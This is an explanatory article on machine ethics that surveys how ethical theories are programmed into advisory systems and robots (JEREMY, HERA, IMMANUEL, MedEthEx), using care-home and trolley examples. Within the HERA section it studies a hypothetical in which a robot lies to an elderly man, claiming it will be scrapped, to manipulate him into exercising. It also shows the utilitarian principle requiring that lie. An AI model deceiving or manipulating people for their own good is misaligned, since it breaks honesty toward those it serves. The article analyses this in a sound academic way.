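# Implementing Ethical Principles in Machine Reasoning Systems and Testing Them with Robots

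## What does it mean for a machine to reason from ethical principles?

Machine ethics, a field shared between computer science and moral philosophy, studies how to build machines that take ethical considerations into account when they act or give advice. Researchers have written such programs since the 1990s. Some advise a doctor or an engineer on a dilemma the user types in, and others choose a robot's next movement.

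The decisions are often small. Suppose a robot in a care home brings a resident her afternoon pill and she refuses it. The robot can accept her answer, remind her again later, or tell a nurse. Accepting her answer respects her wishes but may put her health at risk. Repeated reminders protect her health but become a nuisance, and telling a nurse reduces her control over the decision. Medical facts matter a good deal, since missing a heart drug is more dangerous than missing a vitamin, but they do not settle how much her wishes should count against her health.

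If a patient refuses medicine, a robot's designer could fix the response in advance, such as two reminders an hour apart and then a message to the nurse. The magazine Yale Scientific gives this as a case where fixing the response is feasible, because the designers of a robot with little autonomy can foresee the situations it will meet. The designer could instead store an ethical rule in the robot, in a form that people can read, and have the program apply it to the facts of each case. Such a rule is called an explicit principle. A machine that chooses or recommends actions partly on ethical grounds is called an artificial moral agent, a term that does not imply consciousness or responsibility.

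### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

The philosopher James Moor distinguished between those two kinds of design in a classification he first published in 2006. His *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) defines an ethical impact agent as any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. Examples include a digital watch, if it gets its owner to appointments on time, and the robot jockeys in Qatar, which reduced the need to exploit children as camel riders. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, usually safety or security, built into its design. For example, a cash machine is designed to pay out the right sum, and a cockpit alarm to sound when the ground is near. The robot with the fixed schedule of reminders is also an implicit ethical agent.

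An explicit ethical agent can pick out the ethically relevant information in a variety of situations and work out what to do, even when its principles conflict. Moor describes it as acting from ethics and not merely according to ethics. A full ethical agent can do this and also has consciousness, intentions and free will. Moor's example is a normal adult human.

Moor wanted researchers to aim for explicit agents because he thought implicit agents were too modest a goal and full agents might never exist. To the objection that nothing can do ethics without consciousness or free will, he replied that a chess computer has neither and still plays well, because it receives the right information and processes it properly. The comparison only partly holds, because chess players agree that a good move is one that helps to win, and no such agreement exists in ethics, so an ethical program is much harder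 to evaluate. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, called computers' lack of common-sense knowledge probably the most serious objection to the project, and he expected explicit agents to do well enough only in a limited set of situations.

Most of the systems that machine ethicists have built are explicit agents, or attempts at them. They include programs that add up pleasure and displeasure, programs that learn which duties outweigh others, and programs that compare a new dilemma with old ones. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), the roboticist Alan Winfield claimed that his robot, which simulates the outcome of each possible action before it moves, is also an explicit agent. He calls it an "ethical zombie", and it cannot justify its choices afterwards, but he argues that simulating outcomes and using safety rules to choose among them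 amounts to reasoning about ethics. Learning agents are closer to the border between explicit and implicit agents. If designers put ethical penalties into an agent's training, the finished agent may contain no rule that anyone can read. Moor allowed that implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only in degree.

Moor thought that persuasive justifications would be the best evidence of competence in an explicit agent. Winfield instead treats the ability to justify a decision as a mark of full agents, as do Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey of 48 systems. A nurse who learns only that a robot is an explicit agent therefore does not know whether she can ask it for reasons. Tolmeijer and colleagues also complain that Moor never defined "agent", so one can argue about whether an autopilot is an agent, and they prefer the plainer term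 "ethical machine".

### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid design

A designer who wants an explicit agent still has to decide where its principles come from. The usual scheme comes from *Artificial morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005). In top-down design, people write existing ethical knowledge, such as a theory or a professional code, into the program. This makes the machine's behaviour fairly predictable, but the translation is difficult because people seldom state their ethics precisely enough for a computer. A programmer who has to turn "harm" into a number may lose or distort some of the word's meaning.

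In bottom-up design, the machine learns from examples, which for the refused pill might be several thousand past refusals, each labelled with what a good nurse did. Nobody has to state a rule, but the labels must be consistent and record the features that matter. Even then, the machine may learn the wrong lesson or fail on a case unlike any in its training. A hybrid design combines the top-down and bottom-up approaches. The designers might specify the relevant duties by hand and let the program learn from labelled cases which duty takes priority in which situation.

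Most of the work that Tolmeijer and colleagues surveyed was top-down, and a little under a quarter was hybrid. They count reasoning from stored cases as mostly top-down because people have usually analysed and written down the cases beforehand, and the program applies that knowledge to a new situation.

The literature also uses "hybrid" for a system that draws on several ethical theories. "Pluralist" is a less confusing name for such a system, which has several ethical standards and some procedure for settling conflicts between them. A single-principle system judges every action by one standard. This distinction is independent of whether a system's principles are programmed or learned. A programmer can write a pluralist system entirely by hand, or train a single-principle system on examples that all reflect its principle.

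### The theories that researchers have programmed

Act utilitarianism is the theory that the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure or happiness, counting everyone affected equally. It is a form of consequentialism, the view that actions should be judged by their outcomes. Jeremy Bentham, one of its founders, spoke of "moral arithmetic", and this emphasis on calculation appealed to programmers.

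Under deontological theories, whether an action is right depends on rules and duties. The best known is Immanuel Kant's, whose categorical imperative requires people to act only on a maxim (a personal rule of action) that they could will everyone to follow. A robot that hides the pill in the resident's pudding fails this test because if all carers deceived patients for their own good, patients would stop trusting their food and the trick would no longer work. In Kant's theory, the motive also matters. Tolmeijer and colleagues give the example of John, who means to mislead Sally about the shortest way to work but is misinformed and tells her the truth. For a Kantian, the act is still wrong, although the outcome is good.

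W. D. Ross, writing in 1930, thought that no single principle could capture all of this. He listed several prima facie duties, each of which holds unless a stronger duty overrides it. As Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) set them out in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, there are seven:

- fidelity, or keeping promises
- reparation for wrongs one has done
- gratitude
- justice
- beneficence, or doing good
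- non-maleficence, or not doing harm
- self-improvement

Ross considered the duty not to harm people (non-maleficence) stronger than the duty to help them (beneficence). This ranking explains the common intuition that it is wrong to kill one person to save five. Beyond that, he left conflicts between duties to judgement.

Principlism, which Tom Beauchamp and James Childress published in 1979, is a shorter list of principles for medicine. It takes beneficence, non-maleficence and justice from Ross and adds respect for autonomy. Much then depends on whether a patient's refusal is fully autonomous, which Anderson and colleagues judge by three tests. The patient must understand her condition and what will happen without treatment. She must be free of outside constraints, such as pressure from relatives or lack of money. She must also be free of inner constraints, such as pain, the effects of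 medication or irrational fear. A resident who refuses her pill because the last dose left her confused fails this last test, unlike one who refuses because she has thought it over.

Under the principle of double effect, an action with both good and bad results can be permissible even if the agent foresees the harm, provided that the agent does not intend the harm, that it is not the means to the good result, and that it is not out of proportion to that result. The standard illustration is the trolley problem. Many people would divert a runaway tram from five people onto a side track where it will kill one, but would not push a man into its path to stop it. The death on the side track is a side effect of saving the five, whereas pushing the man saves them only because the tram hits him. *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2022) lists three works that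 apply this principle in a computational framework.

Casuistry is a method of reasoning about a new dilemma by comparing it with earlier cases whose answers people agree on. Particularism is a related but more radical view that general rules are at best rules of thumb, because a feature that counts in favour of an action in one situation may count for nothing in another.

Each approach calls for different information.

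| Approach | What the program needs as input | For the refused pill |
|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | Outcomes: who is affected by each action, how much, and how likely it is | How each option would leave the resident, the nurse and other residents |
| Kantian duty | The intention behind the action, stated as a general rule | Why the robot would remind her, and whether every carer could act on that reason |
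| Ross's duties | The duties each action satisfies or violates, how strongly, and some way to rank them | Harm from a missed dose, and any promise made to her |
| Principlism | The same for the four medical principles, plus facts about the patient's choice | Whether she understands what the pill is for |
| Double effect | Outcomes, intentions, and which effect causes which | Whether her embarrassment is a side effect of calling the nurse or the means of making her give in |
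| Casuistry | Precedents, and a list of the features that matter | Earlier refusals that carers agree were handled well |

All of this information is hard to get. An action's consequences have no natural stopping point, and a different measure of well-being can reverse the answer. Rules need more and more exceptions until they become unmanageably long. A machine has no intentions in the ordinary sense, so a programmer who wants a Kantian or double-effect test has to define what counts as an intention. About half the proposals in the survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues used a single type of theory, most often deontological or consequentialist. Only two were particularist. None relied purely on virtue ethics, which judges the character an action displays, and it is hard to say what a machine's character would be.

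A reader cannot always tell from a program which ethical theory it implements. Some utilitarians favour following whatever rules would maximise well-being in the long run, and a program built on that idea could contain the same rules as a Kantian one. Two philosophers and a computer scientist classified the systems for the survey, and after several rounds they still could not agree on four of the papers.

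### Four demands on a programmable theory

A theory can be respectable philosophy and still be of little use to a programmer. Anderson and colleagues ask four things of any theory that is to guide a machine's actions:

- Consistency: it never makes the same action, in the same circumstances, both right and wrong.
- Completeness: it gives an answer in any ethical dilemma that might come up.
- Practicality: it is possible to follow.
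- Agreement with intuition: what it requires and forbids matches the intuitions of expert ethicists.

Anderson and colleagues consider act utilitarianism consistent and complete, and think it can be made practical. But it conflicts with intuition, since it would permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. Almost everyone finds Ross's duties plausible, but without a procedure for resolving conflicts, they argue, the theory can fail on consistency, completeness, practicality and agreement with intuition. One duty may favour an action that another condemns, which makes the theory inconsistent. It may give no single answer, which makes it incomplete and impractical. And a person can rationalise any choice, including one that any ethicist would reject, by declaring the convenient duty to be the weightiest. Their remedy was to keep several duties and add a procedure for deciding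 between them.

The charge that prima facie duties are inconsistent seems too harsh. A prima facie duty is not a final verdict, so two duties can favor different actions without contradicting each other. The real defect is incompleteness, because the duties do not determine which action to take. A programmer cannot leave that unresolved, since the robot beside the bed must act.

The demand that a system agree with intuition is the most disputable. A convinced utilitarian will say that when intuition conflicts with the utilitarian calculation, the intuition is mistaken. Ethicists also disagree with each other. Anderson and colleagues accept this, and say that their system can learn a principle only as far as the experts agree, and that a program that only advises can leave the hardest cases to its user. This approach gives up some completeness to preserve agreement, which is probably reasonable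 in a care home with a nurse nearby. A robot on its own cannot always leave hard cases to someone else because, as Tolmeijer and colleagues point out, a decision not to act also has a moral side.

### Three questions about any finished system

People who meet one of these machines tend to ask whether it is ethical, and that runs together several things which need different evidence.

A program can apply a good principle incorrectly. Suppose the care robot's principle is to call the nurse whenever a missed dose would cause serious harm. If a programming error makes the robot treat a blank in the medical record as "no harm", the robot will break its principle. Researchers can look for such faults by running test cases. They can also use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a model of the program has a stated property in every situation the model covers. Tolmeijer and colleagues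 stress that such a proof presupposes a correct and widely accepted specification.

No proof about a program can settle whether its ethical principle is right. The rule about serious harm, for example, takes no account of a resident who understands the danger and refuses anyway. Researchers have compared machines' answers with the views of lay people, the views of ethicists and the law, but Tolmeijer and colleagues criticize all three standards. Large majorities once accepted slavery, experts are sometimes deeply divided, and the law doesn't cover most everyday lies. They add that this matters less than it might seem, because people mostly agree on ordinary decisions. Moor would put more weight on the reasons a robot can give than on how often it matches human answers, since humans differ so much. He also distinguished competence from authority. A robot might be perfectly able to choose a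 woman's next meal, but she could still justifiably insist on choosing it herself.

A robot may not carry out the action its program chooses. The program may choose to call the nurse, for example, but the message may never arrive. Faulty sensing is another practical problem. If the camera registers a pill as swallowed when it is lying in the bedclothes, the program will choose the wrong action even though its reasoning is sound. Trials with real robots are the best way to find these problems, which don't arise in a program that only gives advice.

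Researchers do not always test whether a principle is good separately from whether the program applies it correctly. A low score for agreement with ethicists can result from a bad principle or from misapplying a good one, so researchers cannot tell from the score alone what to repair.

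## How is a single ethical theory written as a program?

Act utilitarianism is probably the easiest ethical theory to turn into a program, because it mostly requires addition. Anderson and colleagues began with it. Their program, JEREMY, implements hedonistic act utilitarianism, which counts only pleasure and displeasure. According to the Andersons' project website, Machine Ethics, JEREMY dates to a 2004 workshop.

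### JEREMY

JEREMY gives advice and does not control a robot. The user types in each possible action and the name of each person it affects, then roughly estimates how pleasant or unpleasant the result would be for that person and how likely it is. The program converts the five steps of the pleasantness scale to 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, and converts "very likely", "somewhat likely" and "not very likely" to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. It multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds up the products for each action, and displays the action with the highest total, or several actions if they tie.

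Suppose action A is very likely to give one person great pleasure and somewhat likely to cause another mild displeasure. Its total is (2 × 0.8) + (−1 × 0.5) = 1.1. Action B is very likely to give each of them mild pleasure, for a total of (1 × 0.8) + (1 × 0.8) = 1.6, so JEREMY picks B.

Anderson and colleagues think an ideal program of this kind could follow utilitarianism better than a person does, because it would calculate strictly, favour nobody and consider every possible action. But JEREMY considers only the actions and people that the user enters. If the user forgets the second person in the example, A scores 1.6 and B scores 0.8, so the advice changes from B to A.

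Anderson and colleagues gave up on the theory because it permits killing one person to save five, and JEREMY has this problem even when the user enters everything correctly. The victim contributes −2 × 0.8 = −1.6 and the five survivors contribute 5 × 2 × 0.8 = 8, so killing him scores 6.4. Leaving him alone reverses all the signs and scores −6.4, so JEREMY recommends killing him. Its input screen has no place to record that the victim has a right not to be killed, or that someone would be using his death to help the others. Diverting a runaway tram onto one person and pushing a man in front of it would therefore produce identical entries and scores.

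Another fault comes from JEREMY's simplified scale, not from utilitarianism. The lowest possible score is −2, so a death counts the same as any other "very displeasurable" result. Very likely mild pleasure for three people (3 × 0.8 = 2.4) would therefore outweigh one very likely death (−2 × 0.8 = −1.6). A utilitarian would reject that answer and ask for a wider scale, but somebody would then have to decide how many mild pleasures equal a death, and many of the verdicts would depend on that number.

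Anderson and colleagues moved on to a program that learns which duties outweigh others. Another response is to keep a fully specified theory but give the program more information about how each outcome comes about.

### HERA and causal agency models

HERA, short for Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents, is a software library that takes this approach. In 2017, Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, described how it checks an action against several ethical principles, each of which gives its own verdict. The input to all of them is a description of the situation called a causal agency model, which contains:

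- the actions open to the agent, exactly one of which it performs
- the possible consequences, each of which is either true or false
- an equation for each consequence, stating what makes it true
- the agent's intentions for each action
- a utility for each action and consequence, which is a positive or negative whole number or zero.

No consequence may depend on itself, even indirectly, so the program can find all the consequences of an action by starting with the immediate ones and then finding what each of those leads to.

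For the version of the trolley problem in which a bystander can divert the tram with a switch, Lindner and colleagues use two equations:

- one dies := switch thrown
- five die := not (switch thrown)

The deaths have utilities of −1 and −5, and survival has utilities of +1 and +5. The bystander who throws the switch intends the five to survive.

HERA also needs a definition of causation, for which it uses the "but-for" test. One thing is a but-for cause of another if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first. The program checks this by setting the supposed cause to false, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, and recalculating the effects.

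The utilitarian principle permits an action if no alternative has a higher total utility. In the trolley problem, throwing the switch kills one person and saves five, for a total utility of −1 + 5 = 4. Leaving it gives 1 − 5 = −4, so the bystander must throw the switch.

The Pareto-inspired principle uses the same utilities but never lets one person's gain offset another's loss. It forbids an action only if some alternative "dominates" it, meaning that the alternative keeps all the action's good consequences, adds no new bad ones, and either brings some extra good or avoids some bad. Throwing the switch does not dominate leaving it, because the person on the side track dies. Leaving it does not dominate throwing it either, so both are permitted. Lindner and colleagues cite a psychological study in which the utilitarian and Pareto principles gave different verdicts in exactly the cases that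 people rated as morally difficult.

For the principle of double effect, HERA checks five conditions:

1. The action itself has a utility of zero or more.
2. The agent intends no bad consequence.
3. The agent intends at least one good consequence.
4. No bad consequence is a but-for cause of a good one.
5. The utilities of the action's direct consequences add up to more than zero.

Throwing the switch meets all five conditions. The fourth matters most here. The death of the person on the side track is not what saves the five people, because they would still be safe if he survived.

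Lindner and colleagues do not work through the case of the man pushed in front of the tram, but their definitions are enough to do so. Only one equation has to change. The five now die unless the man does:

- man dies := man pushed
- five die := not (man dies)

With the same utilities, the totals are still 4 and −4, and neither action dominates the other. But double effect gives a different answer because its fourth condition fails. If the program forces "man dies" to be false, the five die, so the man's death is a but-for cause of their survival.

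| Principle | Throw the switch | Leave the switch | Push the man | Do not push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Pareto-inspired | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Double effect | Permitted | Not applicable | Forbidden | Not applicable |

The "not applicable" entries follow Lindner and colleagues' table, because refraining has no direct consequences in their models. Elsewhere in the paper, they call refraining permitted. A program that only checked the five conditions would forbid it. An action with no consequences cannot be intended to produce a good one, so it fails the third condition, and its utilities add up to zero, so it fails the fifth. The bystander next to the man would then have no permitted option, so the designers need a separate rule for doing nothing.

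### How the description can decide the verdict

The verdict on pushing also depends on how finely the programmer divides up the event. The model above treats being hit by the tram and dying as one thing. A more careful programmer might separate them:

- man hit := man pushed
- man dies := man hit
- five die := not (man hit)

If "man hit" has a utility of zero and "man dies" has −1, double effect now permits the push. Forcing "man dies" to be false no longer endangers the five, because the collision stops the tram. This is an old problem for double effect in philosophy, since a person can always claim to have intended the collision and not the death. A human judge can reply that the two are too closely connected to separate, but HERA cannot, because its input already separates them.

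Lindner and colleagues' boat example raises a similar problem. A boat is about to sink, and the crew can save three passengers by throwing the heaviest person overboard. He will drown whatever they do, so under the but-for test throwing him overboard does not cause his death, and double effect permits it. The Pareto-inspired principle requires it, because it saves three people and leaves him no worse off. Many people would be uneasy with a definition of causation under which the crew did not cause his death. Lindner and colleagues knew of more elaborate definitions but kept the simpler one.

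Their third example is closer to the care home. A robot lies to an elderly man, Mr Smith, to get him to exercise. It tells him that it will go to the junkyard if it fails to motivate him, and he believes it, exercises and becomes healthy. The programmer gives the false belief a utility of −1, good health +5 and poor health −5. The utilitarian principle requires the lie, and the Pareto-inspired principle permits both lying and not lying. Double effect forbids the lie because the false belief is the means of making him healthy.

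In this example, the verdict of double effect depends on whether the false belief has negative utility, and hardly at all on how negative it is. If the programmer gives the false belief a utility of zero, on the view that a harmless false belief is not bad, double effect permits the lie. Lindner and colleagues also consider attaching the −1 to the lie itself, as a deontologist might. Double effect then forbids the lie, as it does when the −1 is attached to the false belief, but now because the first condition fails. A robot explaining the decision would therefore give a different reason.

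LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, argues that researchers misuse philosophers' thought experiments when they treat them as benchmarks for ethical machines, especially when the "right" answer is just what most people chose in a survey. HERA's examples are less open to this criticism because their main purpose is to show where the principles disagree. They show that the program applies its definitions, but they are not evidence that any of the definitions is right.

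### IMMANUEL, and learning what people value

Lindner and colleagues put HERA into a robot called IMMANUEL, which discusses moral dilemmas with people. The robot stores a set of causal agency models and a set of principles. Its program takes one of each, works out whether the action is permissible, and records which conditions it meets or breaks. IMMANUEL then combines the result with prepared sentence patterns and movements. It can tell a person, for example, that double effect forbids a lie because the lie would use a bad means.

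The explanation accurately describes the calculation, since the condition it names is the one that failed. IMMANUEL therefore gives a reason that people can inspect, which Moor wanted from explicit ethical agents. But it cannot justify the model behind that reason. If a person objects that Mr Smith's false belief did him no harm, the robot's only support for the claim of harm is the −1 that somebody entered.

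Lindner and colleagues' experiments suggested that some participants could use the robot to reflect on their own moral views. That is a reasonable use for a machine that reports several conflicting verdicts, but it leaves open what a robot should do when it has to act. *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics* (2023) also points out this gap in work that runs different principles on the same situation.

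Lindner and colleagues say that having to build the models by hand is a limitation, and they offer a partial remedy for the utilities. The robot can hold several models at once, assign each a probability, and update the probabilities as it watches people praise or condemn things. They illustrate this with a deliberately silly example in which the robot does not know whether it should bake a cake or kill three people.

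Four models cover every combination of cakes being good or bad and deaths being good or bad, and each starts with a probability of 0.25. The robot assumes that people praise a good thing with probability 0.8 and condemn it with probability 0.2, and that these probabilities are swapped for a thing that is not good. It then sees someone praise a cake and someone condemn a death. The probability that cakes are good and deaths are bad rises to 0.64, and the probability of the opposite falls to 0.04. The models in which both are good or both are bad each end at 0.16.

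The robot adds up the probabilities of the models in which a principle permits an action. The utilitarian principle now permits baking with probability 0.80 and killing with probability 0.20. The Pareto-inspired principle permits them with probabilities 0.96 and 0.36, because it permits more actions in general. A 0.36 probability that killing three people is permissible is alarming, but it is based on only two observations.

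This method replaces hand-written utilities with a hand-written list of candidate utilities and an assumption about how reliably people praise good things. The programmer still supplies the causal equations and the intentions. Lindner and colleagues left learning these for future work.

### Treating people as ends

HERA's utilities record how good or bad a consequence is, but not whom it is good or bad for. This is a serious gap for Kant's ethics, because his second formulation of the categorical imperative requires people never to treat anyone, including themselves, merely as a means, but always also as an end.

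*A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Lindner and Bentzen, 2018) added this principle to HERA. Its "Kantian" models drop the utilities and list the people involved, the goals of each action, and which actions and consequences affect which people, positively or negatively. An action treats someone as an end if at least one of its goals affects that person positively and none affects them negatively. It is permissible if everyone it treats as a means is also treated as an end.

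"Treating as a means" was harder to define, and Lindner and Bentzen offer two readings. On the narrower reading, an action treats a person as a means if it affects them through something that helps to bring about one of its goals. On the broader reading, it does so if any of its direct consequences affects them. In the trolley problem, the narrower reading permits the bystander to throw the switch, because the death of the person on the side track does not help to save the five. The broader reading forbids it, because throwing the switch affects the person on the side track and none of the bystander's goals benefits that person. Lindner and Bentzen leave the choice of reading, and so the verdict in this case, to the programmer.

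One example shows how the Kantian principle differs from the others in HERA. Bob gives Alice flowers only because Celia will be happy to see Alice pleased. Utilitarianism and double effect both permit the gift because everyone benefits. The Kantian principle forbids it because Bob uses Alice to please Celia and Alice's happiness is not among his goals. If the programmer adds Alice's happiness to the list of goals, the Kantian principle permits the gift.

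This captures part of Kant's ethics, in which two people can do the same thing and only one of them act well. It works less well for a robot. If a care robot reminds a resident to take her pill, and its only listed goal is to save the nurse a visit, the reminder is impermissible. A programmer can make it permissible by adding the resident's health to the list, without changing anything the robot does. The list describes the robot's reasons only if it is connected to how the robot chooses its actions.

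The verdict can depend just as much on the entries about who benefits. In one example, a man wants to end his life because he is in pain. Lindner and Bentzen do not record death as affecting him positively, since he will no longer exist to benefit, so the principle forbids suicide. Someone who thinks that relief from pain is a benefit would make a different entry and get the opposite verdict. The principle permits amputating a leg to survive, because the patient benefits from the goal, although a strict version of double effect would reject harm as a means. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) objects that Lindner and Bentzen's moral evaluation rests on an informal and subjective notion of how people are affected.

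The principle is also very demanding. A passenger must include the taxi driver's earnings among the goals of the journey, and someone defending herself against a murderer must aim at something that benefits him, such as keeping him out of jail. Yet it permits Bob to watch Alice drown, because he does not use her for anything. Lindner and Bentzen therefore add a rule that the agent must choose, among the permissible actions, one whose goals benefit the most people, which requires Bob to rescue her. They could not handle Kant's example of a man who wastes his talents, because both laziness and hard work benefit him, and their models cannot represent why developing a talent is better.

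### Testing a maxim

Kant's universal-law test looks more like a computer procedure because it checks a maxim for a contradiction. *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (Powers, 2006) considers three ways for a machine to run this test. The first is a plain consistency check, in which the machine deduces what to do from the facts and the maxim. The second adds commonsense reasoning, which lets the machine withdraw a conclusion when it learns about an exception. The third resembles belief revision, where a new maxim has to fit with those the machine already accepts.

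The plain check is the easiest to program, but Powers's earlier paper, *Deontological Machine Ethics*, warns that it might forbid only maxims that are obviously contradictory. For example, the maxim of hiding a refused pill in pudding contains no contradiction in itself. The machine would find one only if it also had information about how patients would react. Lindner and Bentzen point out that Powers did not supply a detailed formalization or a working program.

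To address the missing facts, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) propose in *Taking Principles Seriously* that ethical principles should determine which factual question to ask. The question should then be answered by observation, possibly with the help of machine learning. They start with an "action plan", which states the agent's reasons and the action those reasons are supposed to justify. From this they derive a test proposition, a statement that must be true for the plan to be ethical.

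For the generalization principle, their version of Kant's test, the proposition is:

◇ₐ P( ∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) )

C stands for the reasons, A for the action and a for the agent. The arrow means that an agent regards the reasons as justifying the action, P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ₐ means "the agent can rationally believe that". In words, the agent must be able to believe that everyone with the same reasons could act the same way while the reasons still applied to the agent.

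Suppose a thief steals a watch because he wants it and can get away with it. If everyone stole in those circumstances, shops would install better security and he could no longer get away with it, so his plan fails the test. Whether shops would do this is a factual question, and Kim and colleagues suggest asking shop owners. In their ambulance example, a plan to use the siren whenever it would make the journey quicker fails the same test if other drivers would start to ignore sirens that sounded on every trip. When software controls the ambulance, the reasons that count are those of the software's designer, which avoids having to attribute intentions to a machine.

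The result still depends on how the designer words the reasons. Suppose an ambulance company adds a condition, and its vehicles use the siren only when it would save time and the driver's shift ends within ten minutes. Even if every ambulance did this, sirens would probably remain uncommon enough for other drivers to give way, and the plan would pass. Kim and colleagues require the reasons to be the most general ones that the agent takes to justify the action, which should rule out irrelevant details. But the end of the shift may really be the company's reason, and the logic cannot show whether the company has stated its reasons honestly.

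A plan must also pass two other tests. One is the utility test, which requires the plan to produce at least as much total utility as any alternative that passes the other tests. Whether a plan passes the utility test can depend on local habits. For example, pulling into a stream of traffic without waiting for a gap is dangerous where nobody expects it, but can be acceptable where drivers make allowances for it.

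An agent's plan passes the autonomy test if it is compatible with other people's ethical plans. A bystander may therefore drag a pedestrian out of the path of a car, because the pedestrian planned to cross only if no cars were coming. The bystander acts because a car is coming, so the two plans can never apply at the same time.

Kim and colleagues also apply the test to a driver who sees a pedestrian run into the road while another car follows close behind. Braking passes because the following driver might avoid a collision, even if that is improbable. Not braking fails because the driver cannot rationally believe that the pedestrian will escape serious injury. Most people would agree that the driver should brake, but the argument applies a looser standard to the following driver than to the pedestrian. If an improbable escape is enough for the following driver, a programmer could argue that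 the pedestrian might also jump clear. The formula sets no threshold for how improbable an event must be before a rational agent has to dismiss it.

Kim and colleagues use logical notation without defining a deductive system or a formal semantics, and they leave the engineering to others. Two later projects developed the logic further. Singh (2022) formalized the universal-law test and checked it in Isabelle, a program for verifying proofs. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* builds on Singh's work with a logic that includes causal laws with exceptions, so it can represent how universal adoption of a maxim would stop the action from achieving its purpose. It also distinguishes maxims that could not work as universal laws, which correspond to Kant's strict duties, from maxims that could work but that nobody could rationally will, which correspond to his more flexible duties.

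Better logic makes the test more precise, but someone still has to write the maxim. A philosopher interviewed in the University of Kansas' *AI can imitate morality without actually possessing it, new philosophy study finds* suggests that language models, which are designed to be sensitive to context, might approximate the practical judgement that some scholars think Kant's ethics requires. A language model could plausibly draft a maxim or a causal agency model for a situation that no programmer foresaw. The logical test would then apply to whatever it drafted, so people would still need a way to check that the draft included the resident's reason for refusing the pill.

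## How can a machine learn to weigh conflicting duties?

A program with several duties needs a way to settle conflicts between them, which Ross left to judgement. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, chose a hybrid design in which a program learns from examples how to settle these conflicts. They start with dilemmas in which duties conflict but ethicists agree on the right action. A learning program then searches for a general rule that gives the agreed answer in all of them. The researchers try the rule on further dilemmas and revise it wherever ethicists reject its answer. Anderson and colleagues took this method of going back and forth between cases and principles from the philosopher John Rawls, who called it reflective equilibrium.

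### The dilemma in MedEthEx

MedEthEx, an advice program for health-care workers, uses this method. *MedEthEx* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) presents the program as a prototype and a step towards machines that are sensitive to ethical issues when they deal with patients. It handles one dilemma, in which a competent adult patient has refused a treatment that a health-care worker recommended. The worker can accept the refusal as final or try again to change the patient's mind, but cannot force the treatment on the patient.

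The program uses three of the four duties in principlism and leaves out justice. It gives each action a number for each duty.

| Value | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Respect for autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | The action will probably prevent severe harm | It will probably improve the patient's life significantly | The worker accepts a refusal she believes is fully autonomous |
| +1 | It will probably prevent some harm | It will probably improve the patient's life somewhat | The worker accepts a refusal she believes is not fully autonomous |
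| 0 | It will probably neither cause nor prevent harm | Neither action is likely to improve the patient's life | Not used |
| −1 | It will probably cause some avoidable harm | The other action would probably have improved the patient's life somewhat | The worker tries again |
| −2 | It will probably cause severe avoidable harm | The other action would probably have improved the patient's life significantly | Not used |

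The health-care worker does not type in these numbers. MedEthEx asks her questions about the patient and converts her answers into values.

Anderson and colleagues count 18 possible cases. Going without the treatment may cause no harm, some harm or severe harm. It may also cost the patient no improvement, some improvement or a significant one. The refusal is either fully autonomous or not, which gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations. They trained the program on four of them:

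- Antibiotic: a patient refuses a drug that would almost certainly cure a life-threatening infection, because of long-standing religious beliefs. The refusal is fully autonomous, so the worker should accept it.
- Virus: a patient refuses a drug that could only relieve some symptoms, because he has heard false rumours that it is unsafe. His decision is not fully autonomous, but so little is at stake that the worker should accept it.
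- Chemotherapy: a patient with incurable cancer refuses treatment that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain. He has convinced himself, against clear evidence, that he does not have cancer. The worker should try again.
- Facial growth: a patient refuses simple, safe surgery to remove a large benign growth that has damaged his career and social life. His doctor believes that the refusal comes from depression. The doctor should try again.

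For each duty in a case, the program subtracts the less preferable action's value from the preferable action's value. The result, called the duty differential, measures how much more the preferable action satisfies that duty. In the antibiotic case, accepting scores −2 for non-maleficence and trying again scores +2, so the differential is −4.

| Case | Right action | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
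|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| Virus | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Chemotherapy | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Facial growth | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

Swapping the two actions reverses the signs and turns each case into a negative example, a preference that the rule must not endorse.

### The principle it learned

MedEthEx learns with inductive logic programming (ILP), a machine-learning method that finds logical rules to fit a set of examples. The rules must cover every positive example (completeness) and no negative example (consistency). Researchers still use ILP; *XAI-LAW* (2026), for instance, presents a tool that learns legal decisions with it.

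From the four cases, the program learned when one action "supersedes", or is ethically preferable to, another. N, B and A stand for non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy, and Δ marks a differential:

supersedes(Action1, Action2) if

- ΔA ≥ 3, or
- ΔN ≥ −1 and ΔB ≥ −3 and ΔA ≥ −1, or
- ΔN ≥ 1 and ΔA ≥ −2, or
- ΔB ≥ 3 and ΔA ≥ −2.

(The published version also contains bounds of −4, which every case meets.)

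Under this rule, the worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause any harm or deprive the patient of a significant improvement. Otherwise, she should accept it. Suppose a care-home resident refuses a pill because pain is clouding her judgement. The nurse should try again if the pill is a heart drug, but accept the refusal if it is a vitamin that might make the resident feel slightly better.

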